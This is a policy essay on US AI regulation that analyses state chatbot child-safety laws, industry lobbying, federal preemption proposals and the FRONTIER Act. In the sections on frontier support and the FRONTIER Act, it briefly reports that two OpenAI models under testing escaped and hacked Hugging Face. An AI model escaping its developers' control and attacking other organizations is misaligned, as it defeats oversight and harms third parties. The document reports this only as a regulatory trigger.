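In March 2026, Transformer identified six chatbot bills similar to Oregon's SB 1546 but easier on companies, in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could help companies such as Google and Meta that add chatbots to existing products. The bills also limited lawsuits by victims, in some cases by letting only the attorney general enforce the law. Hawaii's protections for minors applied only if the company had "actual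 knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age, and Arizona's applied only if the minor had an account.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. But the industry did not simply write the bill it wanted there. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected that the bill's age provisions could push companies to collect more data about users.

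Google's part in Colorado seems to have been larger. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) cites an anonymous person with knowledge of the matter who said that the nonprofit Healthier Colorado worked with Google on HB 26-1263. A Republican legislator, also speaking anonymously, told NPR that a Google lobbyist had asked them to sponsor the bill. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after using Character.AI, said the bill's Senate sponsor told her a technology lobbyist had approached him too, though he wouldn't name the company. These accounts are fairly good evidence that Google promoted the bill, but they don't show who wrote which provisions.

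Colorado's law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including those built into search engines and those designed mainly for developers or researchers. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, told NPR that Gemini could fall under the first exemption and ChatGPT and Claude under the second. The second exemption is hard to defend for an app that hundreds of millions of people use for everyday questions, but a company could argue in court that it applies. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of the law, defended the exemptions as necessary for ordinary commercial uses of AI.

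The Colorado law requires "technically feasible" measures to protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represented Montoya against Character.AI, objected that companies would decide for themselves what was feasible.

Exemptions like these reduce k. If a law hardly applies to Gemini, Google loses almost nothing by supporting it, so even a tiny fall in the chance of a frontier law would make that support worthwhile. But Google would also have reason to support the law if its only aim were to prevent a stricter chatbot law.

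### How the industry came to support SB 243

There is better evidence of companies using a weak child-safety law to oppose a strong one. In 2025 the technology industry lobbied against both of California's chatbot bills, the strict AB 1064 and the milder SB 243, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI chatbot safety bills under threat as Newsom ponders restrictions* (2025).

*Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that several industry groups then came to support SB 243 as the alternative. By that time, its sponsor had dropped the requirement for independent audits and added exemptions for video games and smart speakers. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support. The pediatricians warned that the weakened bill could mislead parents into thinking their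 children were safe and set a bad precedent for other states.

Newsom signed SB 243 and cited it when he vetoed AB 1064. Common Sense Media blamed industry pressure for the veto in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), which is plausible but hard to prove, since Newsom also had his own objections. The pediatricians were right that SB 243 would set a precedent, as NPR reports that chatbot bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed it.

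The concession model fits this episode well if C is the cost of AB 1064. But a company that prefers a mild chatbot law to a strict one may not be thinking about frontier regulation.

The closest thing to a trade between a narrow bill and a frontier bill came a year earlier. While SB 1047 was pending in 2024, OpenAI supported AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content, according to Tong, in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring ‘watermarking’ of synthetic content*. If OpenAI meant this as a concession, it didn't keep the legislature from passing SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed.

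### OpenAI's ballot measure

After the AB 1064 veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure with similar rules. In December 2025, OpenAI responded with its own measure, which mirrored SB 243. Under both measures, the one with more votes would prevail, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). OpenAI's measure would have required almost nothing new of the company, which already had to follow SB 243, and it could have defeated Common Sense Media's much stricter one. Critics called OpenAI's measure manipulative.

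OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals in January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media gave up its proposed bans on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation and on smartphones in schools. OpenAI accepted age estimation, independent audits and limits on advertising to children. It also committed at least $10 million to the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the previous year.

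The measure needed about 875,000 signatures because it would have amended the state constitution. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, welcomed the agreement but thought the legislature should handle the subject. Legislators passed SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September, two months before the election. The law contains most of the measure's main ideas and adds limits on how long children can use a chatbot.

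*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes tense negotiations over SB 1119. OpenAI told Forlini that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic were equally involved. Three days before the bill passed, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) cites a Politico report that Altman had tried to reach the governor that week, but it is unclear whether he had anything to do with the change. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke.

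If OpenAI hoped to settle for a mild law, it misjudged the politics. It began with a proposal that copied SB 243 and ended up supporting a law with audits, time limits and penalties for each affected child. Common Sense Media kept campaigning after the first concession and used the threat of a ballot measure to get more.

### Where five companies stood on six bills

The table covers three child-safety or deepfake bills and three frontier bills. A dash means the company's own position is unclear. Trade groups don't always speak for every member, so the table marks their positions separately.

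| Bill | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (federal, 2025) | — | Supported before passage | Supported before passage | Supported before passage | — |
| AB 1064 (California, 2025) | Opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed | — |
| SB 1119 (California, 2026) | Supported, August 2026 | Negotiated over terms | Negotiated over terms | — | Negotiated over terms |
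| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Opposed, August 2024 | Opposed, 2024 | Opposed, 2024 | — | Saw more benefit than cost after amendments, August 2024 |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Opposed in 2025; asked to strengthen it in August 2026 | — | Lobbied against it, 2025 | — | Supported, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Supported after revision, December 2025 | — | — | — | Supported after revision, December 2025 |

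AI companies' positions depend more on how much a bill would burden them than on how narrow it is. AB 1064 covered only children's use of chatbots, but OpenAI opposed it. Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the Take It Down Act, as did companies such as Snap and Match Group. Most platforms already prohibited the images it covers.

Frontier bills became easier for AI companies to support as they became weaker. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, and the legislature also removed independent audits from it (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). In New York, lobbyists pressed Governor Hochul to drop a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025). Her revised version followed California's law,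 which has no such ban, and OpenAI and Anthropic then supported the revised bill. Companies can therefore reduce C by lobbying on the frontier bill itself, without offering legislators anything on child safety.

### Political spending

Companies and their executives can also try to reduce p by changing who sits in the legislature. The largest political committee in this field is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 and opposes state AI laws. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who personally gave tens of millions of dollars. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta also set up its own committees in 2025.

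Anthropic spends on the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

The industry's ordinary lobbying costs far less. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million against California's AI bills in the first six months of the 2025 session, Tech Oversight California estimated (Nguyễn, 2025, *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*). Lima-Strong found that Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 to lobby the legislature over the same period, compared with about $94,000 for Common Sense Media.

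OpenAI's pledge to the children's ballot measure was large by those standards but small compared with Leading the Future's budget. This suggests opponents of frontier laws did not expect child-safety concessions to be enough. However, Brockman donated his own money, so his donations are weak evidence of OpenAI's strategy.

OpenAI also opposed broader measures in California while it was backing the one for children. Alexander Oldham, who worked for his family's boat business, had filed two ballot measures to create state watchdogs for AI companies. He withdrew them in February 2026, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", as quoted in SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had asked California's campaign-finance watchdog to investigate his connections, which included a stepsister at Anthropic. Anthropic opposed the measures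 too. Oldham had no money to collect signatures and said he never intended a serious campaign, so the measures were not a large threat to OpenAI.

### Companies that supported frontier rules

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The argument that AI companies concede narrow bills to avoid broader ones like SB 53 doesn't easily explain this endorsement. But Anthropic already published the kind of safety framework that SB 53 requires, so the law required little new of it. The law could even help Anthropic by making its competitors do the same.

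OpenAI and Anthropic also backed California's 2026 bills on AI auditors. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without triggering any of SB 53's disclosure rules. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Ten days later, it endorsed SB 1119. The endorsement is hard to see as a way to avoid frontier regulation, because OpenAI was publicly asking for more of it.

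A skeptic could reply that OpenAI's request was itself a concession. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for a narrow kind of incident, in which an AI model bypasses another organization's security and compromises its confidential information, while legislators might have considered something much stricter after the hack. The theoretical model allows for this, because a modest frontier law can forestall a demanding one, just as a chatbot law might.

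The same doubt applies to OpenAI's call on September 9 for mandatory national regulation, which Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Such rules could be stricter than California's, or they could replace state laws with weaker ones. A company can sincerely want regulation and also want to limit its own liability. Earlier that year, OpenAI had testified for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, and its representative also asked for a unified federal framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*.

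### Other reasons to support a narrow bill

Companies may support child-safety laws to protect their reputations. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children, and grieving parents speaking publicly can badly damage a consumer brand. OpenAI also wanted to distinguish itself from social media companies such as Meta, which had just settled with the states. In its letter to Newsom on SB 1119, OpenAI said the bill "appropriately recognizes that AI is not social media". It may have been trying to forestall restrictions, probably ones like those California was putting on social media feeds.

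A company might also support a bill because it expects the bill to pass anyway. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By June, 11 states had chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, 2026). When a bill is likely to pass, a company that refuses to negotiate may get a worse law.

Supporting a milder law to block a stricter one can save a company as much as in the concession model, even with no effect on frontier regulation. Suppose a strict chatbot law would cost a company 20 and has a 50 percent chance of passing, so its expected cost is 10. If the company supports a milder law that costs 6, and this causes the strict one to fail, the expected saving is 4, regardless of the chance of a frontier law.

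Companies may also support a narrow bill because they agree with it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with built-in protections for users aged 13 to 17, on August 18, before SB 1119 had passed. But a company that has already paid for safeguards also has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for them. Innes and Sam (2008) mention this motive in their study of voluntary pollution cuts, alongside avoiding liability, boycotts and inspections. Anthropic was in an even easier position on SB 1119 because it doesn't allow users under 18. Forlini reports that it negotiated its way out of the bill, though the final law still requires companies like it to check users' ages.

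Pinterest also publicly supported SB 1119, according to the Los Angeles Times. It doesn't develop frontier models, so it had no frontier law to avoid. A company can therefore have enough reason to support the bill even when it isn't trying to avoid a frontier law, though we can't infer OpenAI's reasons from Pinterest's support.

### What would distinguish the explanations

If companies support chatbot bills as a concession to avoid frontier regulation, they should support them most strongly in states where a frontier bill has a good chance of passing. Researchers could test this by comparing a company's positions across the 34 states with chatbot bills, accounting for how strict each bill was and whether it was likely to pass. Google's support for bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, none of which has a frontier law, is slight evidence against the concession explanation, but it isn't decisive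 because other states can copy a mild law.

A company that supports a bill only because it will pass anyway would probably wait until the bill has the votes and then ask for amendments. OpenAI's timing on SB 1119 fits this pattern, since it published its endorsement on August 31, the day the legislature passed the bill. But OpenAI had started working on the ballot measure much earlier. If companies care most about their reputations, endorsements would probably follow lawsuits and bad publicity, and come from the companies with the most child users. A company that sincerely agrees with a law would be likely to resist attempts to weaken it in private, even if the law imposed no costs on its rivals.

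The best evidence would be what lobbyists tell legislators. An email in which a lobbyist argued that a state no longer needs a frontier bill because it has a chatbot law would directly support the concession argument. Industry groups made a similar argument against AB 1064 when they presented SB 243 as the better alternative, but both bills were about children. Lawsuits against AI companies could make internal memos public, as they have for social media companies. But even a memo that explained a company's full reasoning would establish only its motive, and researchers would still have to find out whether the chatbot law had made a frontier law less likely.

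## Trading child-safety law for limits on state frontier law

Federal bargaining is the most direct test of the substitution claim because politicians in Washington have since 2025 openly proposed trading child-safety laws for weaker frontier regulation. In the states, observers mostly have to guess whether anyone is making such a trade.

The proposals differ greatly in what they would do to frontier regulation. Some would stop states from regulating AI developers without creating federal duties to replace the state ones, and offer child-safety laws, or an exception for them, in return. Child-safety law would then replace frontier regulation. Others would replace state frontier laws with a federal one and leave child safety to the states, so frontier developers would still have duties, possibly stricter ones.

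### The executive order and the White House framework

Congress's first attempt at preemption failed. In July 2025, as Future of Privacy Forum recounts, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Just before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a five-year version with an exception for child safety, then backed out. She said Congress shouldn't block the states until it had passed protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

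President Trump tried another approach with Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also called for a legislative framework for Congress. This framework was not to propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state AI laws that protect children, according to Kraus's *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (2026).

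The exception limited what the White House could ask Congress for. The words "otherwise lawful" also left room to argue that a particular child-safety law was unconstitutional. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the exception would matter only if Congress wrote it into a statute.

The promise to spare child-safety laws was less clear in the framework the White House published on March 20, 2026. It advised Congress to let states enforce "laws of general applicability", "including particular laws to protect children". Lawyers often use "general applicability" for laws that don't single out one technology or industry. A ban on child sexual abuse material is general in this sense, because it applies however someone made the image. New York's Article 48 applies only to AI, so on this reading Congress could override it. But "particular laws to protect children" suggests a broader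 exception, and Kraus considers the passage ambiguous. He contrasts it with Blackburn's draft AI bill, which would keep any state child-safety law that protects minors better than the federal one.

The framework proposed barring states from regulating AI development, which Kraus thinks would probably displace SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, though perhaps not its incident reporting. The only replacement it offered was a recommendation that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models. It also opposed creating any federal body with power to write AI rules. To protect children, it proposed age checks, parental controls and features to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. If Congress had enacted the framework as written, companies would have gained some child-safety duties and lost most of their duties under state frontier law.

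### The June offer

The White House made the exchange more explicit in June. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the administration was negotiating with senators to block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass KOSA, the NO FAKES Act, and a federal age-verification requirement. The NO FAKES Act would give people a right against unauthorized digital replicas of their voice or likeness. Blackburn, who had asked for this kind of protection a year earlier, was leading work on the text.

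The reported terms included nothing on catastrophic risk. They fit the concession model, in which a company accepts a narrow law to reduce the chance of a frontier law. An ordinary chatbot law might lower that chance a little in one state, but preemption would lower it almost to zero in every state for as long as it lasted. In the earlier example, a frontier law would cost the company 100 and had a 30 percent chance of passing, so the company would gain from accepting a child-safety law that cost up to about 30 in exchange for preemption. Without preemption, if the child-safety law only lowered the chance to 20 percent, the limit would be 10. Companies could therefore benefit from the trade even if the child-safety law were fairly strict.

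Free-speech groups objected to the package, and its child-safety half was not ready. Child-safety provisions can win votes for preemption only if legislators agree on what those provisions should be, and the two chambers disagreed over KOSA's duty of care. KOSA had long been popular in the Senate, which passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024. The House worked on its version as part of a package in June 2026, and a Senate committee took up the bill in August. Senator Rand Paul, who had voted against the earlier version, objected in September, and state attorneys general sent a letter about the bill in November.

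### A federal frontier law as the price

Six days before Stan's article appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It too would have limited state AI laws for three years, but it offered federal frontier rules in exchange. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and needed a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April, moved her to support the bill. She thus accepted preemption largely to get the federal duties, and concern about frontier models, not about children, made her willing to negotiate.

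*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the labor federation AFL-CIO among the critics of the draft's preemption clause. Two technology trade groups supported the draft. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive discussion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a June 16 letter that the industry would use the preemption clause to challenge state laws in court.

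In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the draft, said it would set a national standard while "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children". But the exceptions listed in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* don't mention children, so a state chatbot law would have been exempt only if it qualified as a general law or as a rule on how companies deploy or offer AI.

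### Bullock's case for fixing the draft

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written. His essay is useful because he wants both a federal law and room for states to regulate.

He thinks that serious regulation of AI may become necessary within a few years and that only the federal government could carry it out. Because agencies take a long time to build expertise, he thinks Congress should start now, even with modest rules. The draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to write rules for auditors. Illinois's law grants no comparable rulemaking power, and Bullock expects its auditors to be lenient with the companies that pay them. He also points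 out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, whereas a federal agency with power to set minimum standards could demand more.

His objection concerns the phrase "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, which defined the state laws the draft would override. Courts tend to look at what a law does in practice, so a state can't escape preemption just by rewording it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. A chatbot law addressed to "operators" might fail in the same way if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock cites Idaho's chatbot law as one that a court might or might not uphold.

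He worries even more about losing laws that states have not yet written. He argues that state frontier laws were meant as a foundation, and that legislatures will probably accept stricter ones as the risks become harder to deny. A three-year bar would prevent those laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

Bullock would accept replacing state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects. He predicts that most AI safety advocates, and other opponents including child-safety groups, would then support the bill or become neutral. If he is right, fewer groups would defend the state frontier laws. Whether that hurt frontier regulation would depend on how good the federal rules were.

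### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill that followed is close to the exchange Bullock described. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains that Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the frontier part on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers of duties, and each tier adds to the one below:

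| Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| All that train a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; have a compliance audit every year |
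| Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a federally licensed organization |

The assessors of the largest developers would judge whether a company had kept its promises and whether its precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state frontier law contains the second test. That test is loose, because there is no accepted way to estimate the benefits or the risk, and a company could justify a considerable risk by predicting enormous benefits.

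The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would also require developers to report some incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover. They would have to report losing control of a model or having its weights stolen, even if no one died or was injured. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July 2026 incident in which its models escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

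On paper, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws it would displace. But the Commerce Department would have to write the rules and use the powers the bill gives it, and Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown skepticism about AI safety. If the department did little, state attorneys general could partly make up for it, because the bill lets them sue developers under several of its provisions.

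### SB 53 and Article 48 under section 9

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, or incident reporting. The July 2026 *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as Section 9(b)'s targets.

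Most of SB 53 falls within these areas. California could no longer require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, send summaries of internal risks to the state, or report critical incidents. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably survive, because section 9(b) covers what a developer discloses and doesn't mention retaliation against employees.

A court might save more of SB 53 because of the word "new". If "new" covers only duties that a state creates after the federal act passes, California could keep enforcing SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Trahan's summary shows that the sponsors intended otherwise, but judges often give more weight to a statute's words than to its sponsors' explanations.

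If the FRONTIER Act did preempt SB 53's duties, some companies would no longer need a safety framework under either state or federal law. Suppose a developer earned $600 million last year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. California counts it as a large frontier developer and requires a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to publish model reports and report critical safety incidents. But it would not require a framework, since the company has spent less than $1 billion, and it would stop California from requiring one. A developer with little revenue and $2 billion in spending could face the federal framework requirement but not California's.

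Section 9(b) also doesn't expressly preempt some of the most demanding kinds of state law, such as a duty of reasonable care or a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, because these aren't rules about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A state could argue that it was still free to pass the main provisions of SB 1047. A developer would reply that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme, and courts can find preemption on that ground even when a statute doesn't state it.

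Article 48 would fare much better than SB 53. It regulates how chatbots treat minors, for example by banning flattery and unprompted questions about their feelings. None of this falls within the three areas. Section 9(c)(3) also protects it by preserving state laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms arising from the use of AI. New York could therefore enforce Article 48 when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, though companies could challenge it on free-speech grounds.

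The savings clause for minors is unusually broad. Another clause preserves state rules for companies that deploy AI systems only if the rules put no duties on how developers train, test or release models, but the clause for minors has no such condition. A state could therefore require a developer to train its model not to manipulate children, or enact the Future of Life Institute's proposal that an outside evaluator approve chatbots for minors before release. It still could not require an outside audit of whether the model might help someone build a biological weapon.

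A legislature might try to use the child-safety exception for broader purposes by arguing that catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic threaten children too. But a court that looked at a law's practical effect, as in the pork case, would probably refuse to treat a frontier law as child protection. The clause gives states a strong reason to focus their AI legislation on child safety, where they could regulate developers in detail. Even a bill that strengthens federal frontier rules could therefore lead states to pass child-safety laws instead of frontier laws.

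### Trahan's revision

On November 19, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary of a rewritten bill that would turn section 9(b) into "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people better. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewritten bill would expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan has not released the full text.

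The effect of a floor on SB 53 would depend on how courts compared the two laws. If they compared the laws as a whole, they might find SB 53 preempted, because the FRONTIER Act is more protective overall. If they compared them provision by provision, California could keep its framework requirement for the developer with $600 million in revenue, because federal law would require less of that company. Congress could specify in the bill which comparison applies. A floor would also let states pass stricter frontier laws later, which addresses Bullock's main worry.

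| Proposal | State frontier laws | Federal frontier duties | State child-safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | States could not regulate AI development | None | Partly spared; scope disputed |
| Offer to senators, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | None reported | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Transparency, incident reports and audits | Safe unless they regulate development |
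| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Barred in three areas, with no end date | The draft's duties plus emergency orders | Expressly spared |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only weaker laws displaced | Expanded reporting and audits | Probably spared |

### The case for a single standard

At a Washington panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued that differing state laws burden companies that operate nationwide, especially small ones, and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example was online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the information they could use to do it.

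CCIA has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure what companies would save if Congress preempted only frontier laws.

Schruers's argument is much stronger for child-safety laws than for frontier laws. The three state frontier laws have nearly the same transparency rules, and their heaviest duties apply only to a few large companies. Chatbot laws differ on which products they cover, what a chatbot may say and when a company must check ages. Yet the FRONTIER Act would standardize the frontier laws and leave chatbot laws to the states. That choice makes more sense as a way to win votes than as a way to fix inconsistent rules, since the chatbot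 laws are the less consistent of the two.

There is also a principled reason to divide the work this way. Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator whose own frontier bill failed after the White House opposed it, told the panel that states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while Washington handled catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A pathogen made with a model's help in one state could kill people in every state. But Fiefia opposed broad preemption and complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI", referring to the limit in the June draft. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

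Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. A strong enough federal law could become the common standard without a broad ban on state laws, because states would have less reason to add their own.

### After the November elections

As of early December 2026, none of these trades had become law. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, but at the end of November Trahan was still rewriting the bill. The bill will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

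Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They have little reason to accept an offer like the one in June, which would have taken away the states' frontier laws without adding any federal ones. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

Democrats will still need some Republican votes, because they are four short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump remains president, and the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The most obvious thing Democrats could offer in return is preemption of state laws, but a federal floor that leaves every stricter state law in force gives companies much less of the uniformity they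 want. Democrats may have to choose between passing a federal frontier law and keeping the states free to go further.

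## One statute for present harms and catastrophic risk, or separate ones

A legislature that wants both child-safety rules and frontier rules can pass them as two bills or one. Combining them forces members to accept or reject both. Supporters of a combined bill hope that members who want to protect children will accept the frontier rules too, but members who dislike the frontier rules may vote against the whole bill.

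### A vote count with two outcomes

Suppose a legislature has 100 members and a bill needs 51 votes. The table shows two ways the members might vote on a bundled bill.

| What members want | Members | Votes for the bundle, version 1 | Votes for the bundle, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of rules | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Only child-safety rules | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| Only frontier rules | 10 | 5 | 5 |
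| Neither | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 |

As separate bills, the child-safety rules would pass with 70 votes and the frontier rules would fail with 45. In version 1, bundling them gets the frontier rules passed too. In version 2, the bundle falls one vote short, so the child-safety rules also fail, even though 70 members wanted them. The versions differ only in how many of the 35 members who want just the child-safety rules would accept frontier rules to get them.

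Those members have little reason to compromise if a separate child-safety bill is available. They can vote for that bill, let the combined one fail, and still tell parents they acted.

Bundling also affects what political scientists call veto players, people who can block a bill alone, such as a governor or a majority leader who controls the floor. Lobbyists who oppose either part of the bill need to persuade only one veto player to stop both. But that person then has to take the blame for stopping the popular part, which may be a reason to let the whole bill through.

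### Utah's HB 286

Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, introduced a bundled bill in January 2026. Its frontier part closely resembled California's SB 53. The version that reached the House floor, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), used SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Developers above both would have had to publish and follow a safety plan for catastrophic risks, including risks from models they used only internally.

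These companies would also have needed a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The plan followed the same method as the public safety plan. The company would assess the risks to children, describe its safeguards, use outside evaluators and publish any material change within 30 days. The bill did not list things a chatbot was forbidden to say.

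Large developers would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and 24 hours to alert the police or another public safety agency if a critical incident put lives at imminent risk. The reporting duty was broader than California's because it covered the theft of a model even if nobody got hurt. It also covered individual cases in which a chatbot did something to a minor that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. The chatbot laws in California, New York and Oregon require no such reports to the state, so here bundling improved the child-safety part by adding incident reporting from frontier law.

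The two parts would also have shared a source of funding. Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones would have gone into an account the legislature could use to pay for the attorney general's technical experts. A fine over a chatbot's treatment of a child could therefore have helped pay for expertise on frontier models.

But the frontier thresholds left a large gap in the child-safety part. A company that trained no frontier model, or earned less than $500 million, did not need a child protection plan. Character Technologies, whose app was at the center of the *Garcia* case, would probably have been exempt.

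### How HB 286 died

A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on January 27, with two members absent, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On February 5 the House "circled" the bill, Utah's term for setting one aside without rejecting it. A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent its one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo gives no reasons and proposes no amendments. The bill never got a floor vote, and the House struck its enacting clause on March 6, the last day of the session, according to *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) from the bill tracker PRIA.

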